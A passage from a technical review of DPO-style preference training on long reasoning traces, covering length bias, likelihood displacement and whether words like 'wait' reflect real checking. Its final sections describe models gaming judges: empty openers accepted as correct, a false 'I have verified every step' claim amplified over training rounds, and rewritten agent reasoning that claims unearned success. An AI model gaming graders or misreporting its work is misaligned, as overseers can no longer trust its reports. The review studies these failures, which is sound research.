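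In Lu and colleagues' main comparison, the same model's chat answers averaged 262 tokens before training and 372 after DPO on the full dataset. The average was 339 with SamPO, which removed about 30% of the increase, and 283 with a version of DPO that averages over tokens, which removed about 80%. Both methods remove the length term, yet they give very different estimates of how much the loss contributes. There may be no single answer, since the form of the loss also affects how strongly the model learns from differences in the data.

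Researchers disagree about which pairs the length term favours. According to Lu and colleagues, the sum makes the margin too large when the chosen answer is longer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted the loss for 1,000 pairs in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* and found a larger loss, and therefore a smaller margin, when the chosen answer was longer. The second term in the formula could produce either result. It raises the margin of these pairs if training mostly makes tokens more probable, and lowers it if training mostly makes them less probable. Pairs whose margin is lowered get more weight in later updates.

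### Changing the formula

During 2024, several teams modified DPO to control length, working almost entirely with chat answers. Park and colleagues' method, R-DPO, subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward that the model is supposed to maximise. When they carried this through the DPO derivation, the margin became

$$m_{\text{R-DPO}} = m + \alpha\,(T_w - T_l).$$

The penalty has a plus sign because a larger margin means a smaller update. When the chosen answer is longer, length accounts for part of the preference in the formula, so the model learns less from that pair. With the penalty, a model trained at a β of 0.05 wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO at 0.5. In GPT-4's judgement, it did close to 20% better on dialogue and close to 15% better on summaries.

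The penalty would need rescaling for long traces. Park and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.01 for some of their dialogue runs, where the average gap of four tokens adds 0.04 to the margin. A gap of 5,000 tokens would add 50. The model would learn almost nothing from pairs whose chosen trace is much longer, and would train almost entirely on pairs whose chosen trace is shorter. A length penalty can also remove useful reasoning. The 2025 report on the Ling language models describes one that hurt performance in mathematics and code.

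SamPO draws the same number of tokens at random from both responses, as many as the shorter one has, and adds up only those:

$$m_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta\left(\sum_{t \in S_w}\delta_{w,t} - \sum_{t \in S_l}\delta_{l,t}\right), \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = \min(T_w, T_l).$$

In the example, taking 3,000 tokens from each trace makes both sums 3, so the margin is zero. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat test with a length-adjusted score, the 13-billion-parameter model's win rate was 15.0% with DPO and 17.6% with SamPO. The version that averages over tokens scored 14.5%, even though its answers were much shorter. Lu and colleagues argue that averaging smooths out useful variation between tokens.

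Liu and colleagues' LD-DPO keeps every token but gives less weight to those beyond the length of the shorter response. If $T_{\min}$ is that length and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, it replaces the log-probability of a response with

$$\log\hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le T_{\min}} \log p_t \;+\; \alpha \sum_{t > T_{\min}} \log p_t.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the extra tokens. Applying an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to both the model and its reference copy reduces the margin in the example from 0.5 to 0.25. Across six versions of three model families, answers were 8–38% shorter than with DPO, and length-adjusted win rates were higher. The best $\alpha$ for the chat-tuned models was between 0.3 and 0.6, so the extra text must have contained some useful information about quality.

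One experiment by Liu and colleagues is hard to explain with a simple account of the length term. They lowered the weight of extra tokens only in rejected answers, which should weaken the push against long answers and make the model write more. Instead, its answers on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 393 tokens to 351. Liu and colleagues argue that making a long rejected answer less probable doesn't by itself make the short chosen one more probable, so pairs with a shorter chosen answer work less well than pairs with a longer one. This could explain why Park and colleagues' nearly balanced data doubled the length of the answers. But the imbalance can't be very strong in general, since Hong and colleagues made a model write much less, even with plain DPO, by training it on pairs where the chosen reasoning trace was always the shorter one.

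SimPO has no reference model, so it compares how probable the two responses are now instead of how much they have changed:

$$m_{\text{SimPO}} = \beta\left(\frac{1}{T_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{T_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response should lead the rejected one. A rise of 0.001 per token in both traces leaves this margin unchanged. Results with the method have been inconsistent. Lu and colleagues used it to train a small model on dialogue and got answers averaging 15 tokens, such as "Sure!" where the preferred answer offered to provide links. Shao and colleagues applied it to a Llama model using pairs written by other models, and the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 39.1% to 0.3%. With pairs the Llama model had written itself, the rate rose to 44.4%.

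Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model and averages the changes:

$$m_{\text{norm}} = \beta\left(\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\delta_{w,t} - \frac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\delta_{l,t}\right).$$

According to *Tulu 3* (2024), length-normalized DPO improved on the starting model overall, while ordinary DPO and SimPO did not. The developers used a β of 5 and a limit of 2,048 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues used the same formula and β for Olmo 3, including for its long reasoning traces.

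With traces that long, averaging could let a model move much further from its starting point before a pair stops having much effect. To raise the predicted preference from 50% to 62%, ordinary DPO with a β of 0.1 needs a total gap of 5 in log-probability, however long the traces are. The averaged loss with a β of 5 needs a gap of 0.1 per token, which is a total of 800 if the chosen trace has 8,000 tokens and all the change happens in that trace.

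### Which tokens change

Real changes are uneven across tokens, whereas the example assumes that every token changes by the same small amount. Shao and colleagues compared three open models with their DPO-trained versions. The next-token probabilities differed most near the start of a response and less further on. Later tokens were also easier to predict, with probabilities of up to about 0.9, which leaves less room for improvement.

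Their method, D2PO, therefore gives earlier tokens more weight. It multiplies the change at token $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1 (here $\gamma$ is a rate of decay, unlike in SimPO):

$$m_{\text{D2PO}} = \beta\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T_w}\gamma^t\,\delta_{w,t} - \sum_{t=0}^{T_l}\gamma^t\,\delta_{l,t}\right).$$

A value of 0.98 worked best, and values above 1 did worse than ordinary DPO. A Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, trained on its own answers, reached a length-adjusted win rate of 59.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 53.4% with DPO.

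D2PO removes nearly all of the length term because it gives almost no weight to tokens far into a response. With $\gamma$ at 0.98, the first 200 tokens carry about 98% of the total weight. That may suit a chat answer, whose opening often settles its tone and content. But the first 200 tokens of a reasoning trace may restate the problem, and the decisive mistake may come 5,000 tokens later, where the weight is effectively zero. The pattern that motivated D2PO may also be weaker in traces, since a model can choose throughout a trace whether to check a step or try another approach. Shao and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens, so they didn't test long traces.

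### When both traces become less probable

Likelihood displacement occurs when DPO training makes the chosen response less probable along with the rejected one. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* with three possible responses, A, B and C, to which a model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only training pair prefers B to A. Suppose training lowers A to 0.2 and B to 0.25. The loss has fallen because B is now more probable than A, as the pair requires. But the probabilities must add up to one, so C, which was not in the training pair, has risen to 0.55.

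If training makes both responses in a pair less probable, other responses become more probable, and some of them may be longer than either. This could explain how a model comes to produce lengths that appear nowhere in the data. Park and colleagues' results fit this explanation, though they didn't measure this shift in probability.

A few tokens cause much of the fall. Im and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on chat answers and recorded how much each token's log-probability changed. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest fall in a response was typically around 10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less probable. One such fall would outweigh the entire rise of 8 in the worked example's chosen trace. The concentration of the fall in a few tokens also explains how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the chosen responses less probable,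 since the probabilities of most of their tokens hardly change.

To limit displacement, Im and colleagues average over tokens and add a penalty when the combined probability of the two responses moves away from its starting value. On the Llama model, these changes raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by more than 20% in relative terms, and results on general tests by more than 9%.

Pan and colleagues found that displacement also occurs with long reasoning traces. Their chosen traces were shorter than the rejected ones, so the length term should encourage displacement. But that term can't be the main cause, because SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, barely reduced the displacement.

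### Noise from sampling one trace

When developers rank responses by the final answer alone, the trace that comes with each answer is partly a matter of chance. A model could reach the same answer through a short trace or a long one. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, point out that the ideal loss would use the total probability of an answer over every trace that could lead to it:

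$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_r \pi_\theta(r, y \mid x),$$

where $r$ is a trace and $y$ is now only the final answer. There are far too many traces to add up, so in practice developers use the one that the model happened to sample. If a trace has 8,000 tokens and its answer has 400, about 95% of the terms in the implicit reward come from the trace. Differences in length between the sampled traces then make the updates noisy.

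Their method, BVPO, adds a second set of pairs, for which they switch off the model's reasoning so that it answers directly. The loss is a weighted average of the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BVPO}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{empty}}.$$

With equal weights, the variance that comes from sampling traces falls to a quarter, but half of the training signal comes from answers without reasoning, which may pull the model in a slightly different direction than the ideal loss would. Zhu and colleagues trained reasoning models on general conversations and beat the best competing method by up to 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. The models' average score on six mathematics tests also rose by up to 4.0 points over the starting model, although the training data contained no special mathematics problems.

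This kind of noise doesn't necessarily make a model write more. If the preferred answer comes with the longer trace in half the pairs, the effects on length should largely cancel over a large dataset. If better answers usually come with longer traces, the effects won't cancel, and BVPO would only dilute the overall effect.

### Tests on long traces

Most of these methods have a record only on short text. The second column below gives the margin for the example pair of 8,000 and 3,000 tokens:

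| Loss | Margin | Text in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.5 | Chat answers; traces of thousands of tokens |
| R-DPO, α = 0.01 | 50.5 | Dialogue and summaries, mostly under 100 tokens |
| SamPO | 0 | Summaries and chat answers, up to a few hundred tokens |
| LD-DPO, α = 0.5 | 0.25 | Chat answers of a few hundred tokens |
| D2PO, γ = 0.98 | 0 | Answers of at most 2,048 tokens |
| SimPO | No change | Chat answers; traces of thousands of tokens |
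| Length-normalised DPO | 0 | Chat answers; Olmo 3 traces of up to 16,000 tokens |

BVPO was designed for reasoning models, and Zhu and colleagues tested it on them, but it isn't in the table because its result also depends on the pairs without traces.

Hong and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of losses on long traces. They used the same pairs for every loss and always chose the shorter trace. LCPO, which averages over tokens, shortened traces more than plain DPO, which sums over them. DPO should have shortened them most if the sum were the main thing that amplifies a difference in length. SimPO also averages and shortened traces less than DPO did, though its lower learning rate may explain that. So averaging doesn't reliably weaken what a model learns about length from long traces.

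Pairs in which the chosen trace is longer than the rejected one matter most for explaining added length. Yang and colleagues trained on such pairs with plain DPO, and their models wrote more on every test. The Olmo team used the averaged loss, but with different pairs and a different model, so we can't tell from the two projects how much of that increase came from summing token log-probabilities instead of averaging them. Training the same model on Yang and colleagues' pairs once with each loss would give a direct estimate.

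## Whether hedges and words such as "wait" mark real checking

Longer traces usually contain more hedges and marker words, which look like signs of careful work. The invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5 has both useful and idle ones. "Wait, 15 is in both lists" introduces a correction that changes the answer from 53 to 47. "Hmm, let me try a smaller case" introduces a check that leaves the answer at 47. A model could also write "wait" and then restate its last line.

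A hedge or a word such as "wait" may express doubt, in which case it should be more common after a mistake or while the model has not settled on an answer. It may start a real recheck, in which case new work should follow and sometimes change the result. Or it may be a habit copied from training data, which would appear wherever such text usually has it, regardless of how the solution is going. These can overlap, since a model may have copied the habit of writing "wait" when a result looks wrong. What a model learns from a preferred trace full of such words depends on which of these explanations apply.

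Most of the evidence comes from imitation and reinforcement learning, with only a little from preference training on long traces.

### Where "wait" comes from

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, words like "wait" became several times more frequent, which prompted reports of an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-evaluate its work. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Inherited, Not Invented* by tracking how often open models wrote "wait" at different stages of their training. They measured uses per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500 and treated any rate below 0.05 as near absence.

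Their main comparison starts from pretrained models that rarely use the word "wait". In 18 runs, developers applied outcome reinforcement learning to such a model without SFT first. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18. One 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, though the starting score was low partly because of the prompt format, and the model wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. In the team's own runs on Qwen mathematics models, "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace it. The only related opener those models used much was "however".

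The exception was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens before training and 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens after it. The team suspects that the model already had a latent tendency to use the word, because one stage of Qwen3's pretraining included a larger share of reasoning text.

After fine-tuning on reasoning traces, by contrast, 13 of the 14 models that started without the word adopted it, and the group's median was 3.54 uses per 1,000 tokens. The remaining model opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Some of the 14 also had reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning alone rarely produced the word, so the traces are the likelier source.

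These groups of models also differ in other ways, so it helps that Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints from every training stage. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens throughout ordinary pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training. Mid-training is a later stage that uses more selective data, to which the developers had added thinking traces.

Once a model uses the word, reinforcement learning can make it appear more or less often. The Olmo team's RL-Zero recipe, which skips SFT and preference training, raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. Kou and colleagues trained the same starting model for 400 steps with their own recipe, and the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value, compared with 1.58 times after 400 steps of RL-Zero.

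The researchers also fine-tuned a small Qwen mathematics model to write "wait", using 512 correct traces containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it didn't write the word once in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Its answers had also become much shorter, partly because nearly half of them had been hitting a length limit and received no reward. With a higher limit, the word still disappeared from finished answers, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. A matching model trained on traces with "Next," in place of "Wait," reached 66.6%, so the improvement didn't depend on the word.

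A model's use of "wait" starts as a habit, and the model can become much better at mathematics without it. The word can still be meaningful, since people also learn it from others and use it when they notice a mistake.

### Whether "wait" follows a mistake

If "wait" signals doubt, a model should write it more often when something is wrong. Kou and colleagues tested this by taking a series of correct steps from a solution and inserting one arithmetic error into a copy. The model continued both versions, and the team used a word search, not a judge model, to check whether a marker word appeared within two sentences. The hit rate $H$ is how often one appears after an error, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is how often one appears without an error.

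Under RL-Zero, the hit rate for "wait" rose from 47.1% to 73.7%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 19.9% to 25.4%. Two standard measures separate the changes:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the word distinguishes errors from correct work, and it rose from 0.77 to 1.29. The criterion $c$ measures how reluctant the model is to write the word at all, and it fell from 0.46 to 0.01. The model therefore became better at flagging errors and also readier to write "wait" for no reason. Before the experiment, the team had predicted that the word would lose its link to errors, and the result contradicted them.

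The chance that a "wait" marks a real error also depends on how common errors are. If one step in twenty contained an error, then at the hit and false-alarm rates above, a "wait" would mark a real error 11% of the time before reinforcement learning and 13% afterwards. Most would still be false alarms, even though the word is three times as likely after an error as after correct work. The test also covers only inserted arithmetic slips, which may be easier to notice than a bad plan.

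The same test was applied to Olmo 3 Think's DPO checkpoint, giving a rare measurement of a model just after preference training on long traces. The sensitivity for any marker word was 0.82 at that checkpoint and 1.02 at the end of the reinforcement learning that followed. These words therefore carried information about errors after DPO, but without a score for the SFT checkpoint, it is unclear whether DPO strengthened or weakened the link.

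It is harder to establish whether the word "wait" by itself makes a model revise its reasoning, and an experiment by Kou and colleagues left the question open. They inserted "Wait," after steps that were already correct. According to a judge model, the final RL-Zero model revised the step 20.8% of the time after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next,", compared with 11.7% and 5.0% for the untrained model. But when a panel of people labelled 40 of the continuations, the judge had detected only about a quarter of the revisions they found. A separate automatic measure showed no difference between the two words, but it was also unreliable, since only 5 of 50 changes it flagged were real.

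The main judge's labels also wrongly suggested that reinforcement learning made the model revise less. The panel, ten people with PhD-level training, labelled 60 sentences, some from before RL-Zero and some from late in it, without knowing which were which. By their labels, the share of sentences that revise something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. The labels from the main judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. Those from a second judge model, gpt-oss-20b, roughly matched the panel's, with a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%. The sample is small, and the panel's late figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 4% to 36%, but even 4% would be a rise.

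The panel also read 27 uses of "wait" by the Olmo model after mid-training and considered only 15 of them reflective. In the other 12, the model used the word without reconsidering anything.

### Whether rechecks change the answer

A genuine recheck can still make no difference to the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) compares the accuracy of eight reasoning models' first candidate answers with that of their final answers. According to Kou and colleagues' summary, it found that reflection after an answer is mostly confirmatory. Models also recheck their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking should be more useful. On competition problems such as AIME, they spend more of the trace reaching a first answer.

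This fits Du and colleagues' finding that few steps matter, though in correct solutions hesitant steps were among the most likely to matter. A check that confirms an answer can still be useful, because nobody knows in advance which checks will find an error. If 90% of first answers are right, even a perfect checker will confirm 90% of them.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the model's final answer to a multiple-choice question. Applying the probe at each point of a trace shows how early the answer is settled. On a question about a history term, the probe's confidence was above 90% from the start, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe's prediction changed at about the point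 where a difference between two versions of the language appeared in the trace.

To see whether marker words follow the same split, the team took 522 of DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and separated out the 215 in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each step in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of the steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the others.

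That supports the view that hesitation reflects real uncertainty, but less strongly than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says these moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe records a large shift, but if the two groups of traces were equally long, nearly a quarter of the moments would come from traces in which the answer never seemed to be in doubt. The labels also come from a single judge model, and Kou and colleagues' audit shows how wrong such labels can be.

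The timing is even less clear. If a word marks a change of mind, the probe's prediction should shift near it. Boppana and colleagues looked for a change of at least 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift as elsewhere on MMLU, but not on GPQA, a harder science test. For GPT-OSS, another model, the words tended to come before the shift. Changing the window and threshold also changed the results substantially.

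The link between hesitant wording and the probe's uncertainty therefore holds for whole traces but not reliably for single moments. Difficulty could explain the link even if the model rechecks nothing. A hard question may keep the probe uncertain and also lead the model to write more hesitantly, because the traces it learned from were hesitant on hard questions.

The two studies are compatible, because a model could hesitate more on questions where its answer is unsettled and still do most of its explicit rechecking after it has settled on an answer. Neither group of researchers applied preference training themselves, so both studies describe habits that a model would already have when preference training begins.

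### What preference training does to these words

The best direct evidence comes from two sets of figures that Kou and colleagues report separately. They followed Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model through SFT, and then through the reinforcement learning that starts after DPO. The difference between the end of one series and the start of the other covers the preference training on long traces:

| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Share of uses in the form "Wait," |
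|---|---|---|
| SFT, first checkpoint measured | 5.1 | 92.1% |
| SFT, last checkpoint measured | 4.8 | 91.7% |
| After DPO | 3.9 | 55.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.5 | 78.2% |

Kou and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it is possible because they sampled both series on the same 300 problems, with two attempts at each and the same temperature. The drop in the comma form, from 91.7% to 55.0%, is far larger than sampling error. The comparison holds only if DPO began from the last SFT checkpoint or one very like it, and the data come from one training run.

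A comma doesn't affect whether a step is sound, so at least part of what the model learned at this stage was style. The same stage also raised its scores in programming and competition mathematics. Those gains didn't come from a higher density of "wait", because the word became about a fifth rarer per token. The number of uses per trace may not have fallen, since traces that grew by about a quarter would contain as many as before.

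The training pairs may explain this. If the small Qwen model that wrote the rejected traces used "Wait," more often than the large one that wrote the chosen traces, DPO would have made that form less likely. Counting both forms in the chosen and rejected traces would test this.

ThinkPO, whose preference pairs favour marker words such as "wait", increased the number of these words in the model's traces. Yang and colleagues counted them on MATH-500 every 300 steps. The count rose early in SFT, levelled off after about 1,200 steps, and rose again under DPO. They included only correct answers so that bursts of "wait" in failing traces wouldn't inflate the figure. But they report a count, not a rate, and the same model's MATH-500 traces became 35% longer, so the increase could be due to longer traces in the same style.

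Preference training can also discourage revisions. In *RetroThinker*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Moshi, a speech model, to mark each of its reasoning steps as right or wrong while it solves spoken grade-school problems. When it marks a step as wrong, it writes a corrected version and continues. Some corrections are unavoidable because the model starts reasoning before the speaker has finished. In one example, it writes "The rug is 5 feet wide", marks this as wrong after hearing more, and corrects it to say that the rug is 5 feet wider than the chair.

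The team then applied DPO, with correct and concise traces as chosen examples and incorrect traces as rejected examples. When the model had heard roughly 95% of the question before it began, the average trace shrank from 134 tokens to 100. The share of problems with at least one revision fell from 65.1% to 7.2%, while accuracy rose from 24% to around 35%.

The right answers clearly did not depend on those revisions. But the two sides differed in correctness as well as length, so this doesn't test a preference for brevity alone. Wrong traces probably contained more mistakes and therefore more revisions, which would make revisions more common on the rejected side. The model may also have made fewer mistakes that needed correcting. In a setting where reasoning began earlier, Shih and colleagues sorted the revisions that remained after DPO: 23% corrected an error of logic, 32% took in something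 the speaker had just said, and 42% were worded as corrections but repeated the original step with no logical change. These traces are also far shorter than those of a model like Olmo 3.

Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, made rechecking itself part of the preference, using long mathematics traces. A language model labels each step as progress, if later steps rely on it, or as review, if it only checks or restates earlier work. Each trace $y$ then gets a redundancy score,

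$$R(y) = \frac{\text{review steps}}{\text{all steps}} + \frac{\text{tokens in } y}{\text{average tokens for that problem}},$$

and among correct traces, those with low scores become the chosen ones. Suppose the average for a problem is 4,000 tokens. A trace of 3,000 tokens with 20% review steps scores 0.95, and one of 6,000 tokens with 50% scores 2.0. Length accounts for most of that difference, so even here the model could satisfy the preference mainly by writing less.

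After training, a 7-billion-parameter model used 43% fewer tokens on five mathematics tests, and its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.0%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used 36% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 49.9%, though its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about four points. The training combined DPO with reinforcement learning under a length penalty and SFT on traces with many review steps removed, so DPO's separate effect is unknown. The results still suggest that much of the reviewing in such traces is unnecessary on most problems.

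Graders of chat answers penalise hedges, so the pairs they label may be tilted against hedging. Counting the hedges on each side of the pairs before training can detect this. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on opinion questions, using pairs that set one demographic group's majority answer against another's. For some runs, GPT-5.4 wrote short reasoning supporting each answer. The team compared the reasoning written for the two groups' answers and found no systematic difference in length or in hedges such as "perhaps", "might" and "somewhat". These texts were only 60 to 120 words long, but the same count works on traces of any length.

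### What a count of marker words can show

How often a model writes "wait" can depend heavily on the problems, prompt and temperature. At a temperature of 1.0, the final RL-Zero model wrote "wait" 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens. At 0.6 it wrote the word 76.5 times, and 29% of its responses hit the length limit. On one test of science and engineering questions, with worked examples in the prompt, it wrote the word only 0.22 times. Differences this large could easily hide the effect of a round of preference training, so the problems, prompt and temperature have to be the same in the counts before and after training.

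With fixed settings, a change in the rate of hedges and words such as "wait" per 1,000 tokens shows that training altered the model's wording. Comparing the new rate with the rates in the chosen and rejected traces shows whether the model followed the pairs. Evaluations should also report the number of these words per trace, because a model that only writes longer traces will raise that number but not the rate.

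Neither number measures how much checking a model does. The "wait" that Kou and colleagues planted disappeared while accuracy rose, and a model can recheck a step after "however", "but" or no signal word. A higher count could equally come from more corrections, more idle confirmations or a habit of starting sentences with these words.

Their injected-error test would be more informative if someone ran it on the same model before and after preference training and also recorded whether the continuation corrects the mistake. If the hit rate rose without more false alarms, and the model corrected more mistakes, that would mean it had become better at checking. If false alarms rose as fast as hits and the model corrected no more mistakes than before, it would mostly have learned to write words such as "wait".

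## Whether models learn shortcuts that win comparisons

If a judge tends to prefer traces that contain "wait", a model can win more comparisons by writing the word without checking anything. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal without doing what the developer meant the signal to measure. How much the model can exploit the judge's preference depends partly on whether it trains once on a fixed set of pairs or repeatedly on pairs of its own new traces.

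### Fixed pairs and repeated rounds

With a fixed set of pairs, the judge labels every pair before training starts. Its flaws reach the model only through those labels, so the loss can reward only features that differ between chosen and rejected traces. If no trace in the set claims that an expert has approved the answer, training doesn't reward the model for making that claim, even if the judge would have preferred traces that made it.

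The developer repeatedly samples new traces from the trained model, has the judge compare them, and trains the model again. Suppose 10% of a model's traces end with "I have verified every step", whether or not the model has verified anything. When only one trace in a pair has this sentence, the judge picks that trace 70% of the time. Among 1,000 random pairs, about 180 have the sentence in only one trace, and that trace wins about 126 times and loses about 54 times.

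A model that fits these labels exactly must have implicit rewards that differ by log(0.7/0.3) between traces with the sentence and traces without it. DPO therefore multiplies the odds of the sentence by

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With β at 0.5, the factor is 5.4, and the share of traces with the sentence rises from 10% to 38%. Further training on the same labels should not raise that share, because the model already predicts those labels correctly.

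For the second round, the developer samples 1,000 new pairs and uses the new model as the reference. In about 470 of these pairs, only one trace contains the sentence, and that trace wins 329 times and loses 141 times. Fitting those labels again multiplies the odds that a trace contains the sentence by 5.4, and the share of traces with it rises to 77%. The judge is no more biased than before, but its bias has now affected two rounds of training, the second through far more pairs. Some new traces may also contain the sentence twice, so the judge could reward repetition, which was absent from the first set.

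With β at 0.1, fitting the labels exactly would raise the share above 99% in one round. Real training rarely fits them exactly, so the result also depends on when the developer stops training.

### Over-optimisation on a fixed set

Training on a single fixed set can also lead to over-optimisation, where the measure that training improves keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for the older method, which uses a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit.

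They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, each at seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. With the loosest settings, most runs were at their best after only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reward models also fitted these win rates well:

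$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$, and moving past that point makes the summaries worse.

The team also measured how much of the variation in implicit reward could be explained by length alone, using summaries the models wrote themselves. Length explained more of it for smaller models and for models that stayed closer to their starting point. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, relies more on simple features. Quality still fell when they added Park and colleagues' length penalty, so length can't have been the only problem.

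The likelihood displacement described earlier also appeared in a toy experiment with a single pair, where a small network moved a lot of probability to sequences outside the pair. A fixed set of pairs therefore limits which features the loss can reward, but not what the model ends up writing.

Nobody appears to have measured this rise and fall for long reasoning traces. Pan and colleagues saw accuracy drop after plain DPO on such traces, but they didn't vary β to find where the decline begins.

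### Length over repeated rounds

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an early system in which a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters judged its own answers. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them out of five, and the researchers trained it with DPO on pairs built from those scores. On average, its answers were 42% longer after one round and 2.3 times their original length after two.

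The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The researchers note that longer answers may have contributed. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7%, which could be chance. But the model also became a slightly better judge, with its agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% of pairs before the first round to 81.7% at the end. In a small blind comparison, the researchers also preferred the later answers. The model therefore improved somewhat as its answers grew longer, but the experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the higher win rate.

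Answer length grew even more in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), where a separate reward model ranked the answers. Without a length penalty, answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round and contained meaningless repetition. Their length-adjusted win rate was 12%, far below the raw win rate. A length penalty largely prevented this growth. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) also reports a lower length-adjusted win rate in the third round, whether the implicit reward or a judge model ranked the answers. Its researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts every round contributed.

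These results all come from chat. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) comes closer to long reasoning traces. In it, a model learns to reason step by step, compares its own candidate steps, and trains on the results with DPO over several rounds. But each pair contains only single steps, so the judge never compares a long trace with a short one.

### Empty reasoning that judges accept

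A judge's weaknesses matter more when the model being trained can find them by trial and error. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered one when a reinforcement learning run collapsed. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared each response with a reference answer. The model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote openers of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

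The team then tried ten such empty responses on a range of judges. On one set of questions from many subjects, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 0.5%. To fix this, the team took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled it wrong, and added the results to judges' training data. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten responses, and their verdicts on ordinary answers still closely matched people's.

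A full trace that misdescribes what happened is a more realistic danger than a bare opener, which would presumably lose to a full solution in a pairwise comparison. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this with 800 records of agents doing tasks on websites. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one case, the agent had clicked on 31 March instead of 30 March. The judge changed its verdict from failure to success after the researchers rewrote the reasoning to say that the agent had selected the right date.

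Inventing progress in this way raised the rate at which GPT-4o and another judge wrongly reported success by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident tone, with no new claims, added 5 to 10 points. Rewriting the reasoning to look slow and careful, with explicit self-checks, had relatively little effect. Training with such judges would therefore reward claiming success more than adding hesitation. Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning only reduced GPT-4o's increase from 27 points to 18.

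### Training against a judge

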